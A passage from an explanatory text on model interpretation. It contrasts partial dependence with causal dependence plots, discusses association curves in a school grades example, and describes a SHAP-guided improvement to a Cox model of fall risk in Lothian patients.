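For a row with P = 0.5 and F = 0.35, the equation gives an F of 0.25, so the deviation is 0.10, and the best model predicts 0.35 − 0.25 = 0.10. If P rises to 1, F becomes 2.10 and the prediction rises to 1.10. Partial dependence would instead hold F at 0.35, so the prediction would fall to −0.65. A policy that raised parents' income would have the first result, unless it also froze school funding.

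When P is 1, F is nearly always between 1.6 and 2.4, so no real row combines a P of 1 with an F of 0.35. This may explain why the partial dependence curve for Loftus and colleagues' random forest rises with P, even though P's true direct effect is negative.

Loftus and colleagues prove that partial dependence always shows a column's direct effect on the prediction, whatever the causal graph. They stress that it may not show the column's direct effect on the outcome. Using measurements of molecules in human cells, they examine how the predicted level of one protein, p44/42, responds to another, PKA. In partial dependence, ALE and SHAP plots, the prediction falls as PKA increases, but it rises if the molecules that PKA affects change too, as a causal graph from biology implies they would.

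The same procedure works for a variable that the model doesn't use, as long as the variable is in the graph. An auditor could examine how a person's sex affects a prediction through occupation or working hours, even if the model has no column for sex. A partial dependence curve for sex would be flat, so it wouldn't show this effect.

Like the causal variants of Shapley values, these plots depend on the assumed graph being correct. If several graphs are plausible, Loftus and colleagues suggest drawing the range of curves they produce, though this covers only the graphs the analyst considered. Even a correct graph of the inputs doesn't ensure that the model's predictions respond to an intervention as the real outcome would. In the barometer example, X is the only input, and its causal dependence plot is again a line with slope 0.5. The plot correctly shows how the prediction would change if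 someone turned the needle, but turning the needle wouldn't change the weather.

### Claiming only an association

An analyst who can't defend a causal graph can still try to learn about associations. X/2 describes the association exactly, because Y is on average half a unit higher in rows where X is one unit higher.

Freiesleben and colleagues recommend starting with a question about the data and checking whether an ideal model could answer it. In their school example, the question is how the expected mathematics grade varies with the Portuguese grade. A model ideal under squared error predicts the expected mathematics grade given all the columns, so averaging its predictions over pupils with the same Portuguese grade gives the answer. These averages form the plain average curve, not the partial dependence curve, which would answer a different question.

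The estimate can be wrong because the trained model may differ from the ideal one and because the analyst has only a limited number of rows to average over. In the school example, an interval that accounts for both errors is narrow for Portuguese grades between 8 and 17 but wide outside that range, where there are few pupils. Most of the uncertainty comes from the model. The interval is valid only if the training procedure produces models that match the ideal one on average, which nobody can test.

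To get more data points at each grade, Freiesleben and colleagues make six copies of the data and shift the Portuguese grade by one, two or three points in either direction. They justify the shifts by noting that pupils' performance and teachers' grading vary from day to day. But a pupil whose grade is shifted from 12 to 15 keeps the other feature values of a pupil with a 12, so the copies move the curve somewhat towards partial dependence.

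It is often simpler to average the real mathematics grades of pupils with the same Portuguese grade. Freiesleben and colleagues think a model is mainly useful when the inputs are easy to collect and the target is expensive to measure or not known until later. A school system might have the other columns for every pupil but mathematics results for only a few thousand. The model can fill in the missing results, as long as the pupils without results resemble those with them.

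None of this shows whether tutoring in Portuguese would improve mathematics grades. Pupils who do well in both subjects may have more time to study.

### Getting from a hypothesis to a test

Explanations are easier to defend when researchers use them as a source of ideas to test in some other way. Yan (2026) used SHAP to improve a model of the risk of falls or related injuries, using data from 220,341 patients aged 50 or over in Lothian, Scotland. Of these patients, 3.85% had a fall or related injury within a year.

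Yan set out to improve a Cox model, a standard tool in medicine in which each column multiplies the rate of an event by some factor. Doctors can interpret a Cox model, but someone has to decide which columns, curves and interactions to include. Yan trained a random survival forest, a version of the random forest that predicts when events occur, and used its Shapley values to suggest changes to the Cox model. *Explainable AI for Data-Driven Design of High-Dimensional Predictive Studies* (2026), apparently an earlier version of the study, describes one of the rules, which was to use a curve instead of a straight line if the correlation between a column and, presumably, its own Shapley values was between -0.1 and 0.1. A U-shaped risk could produce such a weak correlation, for example if very thin and very heavy people both fell more often.

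The suggestions were to drop 15 of the 59 columns, to use curves for age, frailty, body mass index and the deprivation of the patient's area, and to let the effect of age vary with stroke, osteoporosis, frailty and loop diuretic use. The table compares the models on the 20% of patients that Yan held out. Concordance is the proportion of comparable pairs of patients in which the one who fell sooner had the higher predicted risk.

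| | Concordance | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Original Cox model, 59 columns | 0.715 | 73 |
| With SHAP's suggestions | 0.719 | 70 |
| Original Cox model, all 409 columns | 0.713 | 423 |
| With SHAP's suggestions | 0.722 | 129 |

With 59 columns, the gain is 0.004 (95% interval 0.001 to 0.007), or about four more correctly ordered pairs per thousand. That is probably too small to matter to a doctor. With all 409 columns, the gain is larger and the model has less than a third as many parameters, which makes it much easier to check. But the original models had no curved terms or interactions, so they were easy to improve on. Splines and penalised regression, both of which Yan also tried, can add such terms without a forest or SHAP.

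The study still tested a suitable hypothesis, that certain changes would improve predictions. This can be tested directly on held-out patients, whatever the reason for the improvement. A further test would use patients from a later period or from outside Lothian, where all the study's patients came from.

The interaction between age and loop diuretics also suggests the causal hypothesis that these drugs raise the risk of falling more at some ages than at others. Better concordance is not evidence for this hypothesis, because doctors often prescribe loop diuretics for heart failure, which could itself make people fall and may vary in severity with age. Dropping eight classes of medication from the model also does not show that those drugs are safe.

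Zhao and Hastie say that plots can suggest causal hypotheses but should not replace a randomised experiment or a carefully designed observational study. For the diuretics, an observational study could compare people starting the drug with similar people starting another treatment for the same condition, using records of how ill they were beforehand. It could also check an outcome that the drug can't plausibly affect. If the two groups differed on that outcome too, they were probably not comparable before treatment.

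A trial could randomly assign patients to continue or reduce the drug where doctors considered both options safe. If 3.85% of patients fell each year, the trial would need about 8,800 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a one-fifth reduction in that risk. Detecting a difference of the same size between the drug's effects in the older and younger halves of the patients would take about four times as many patients.
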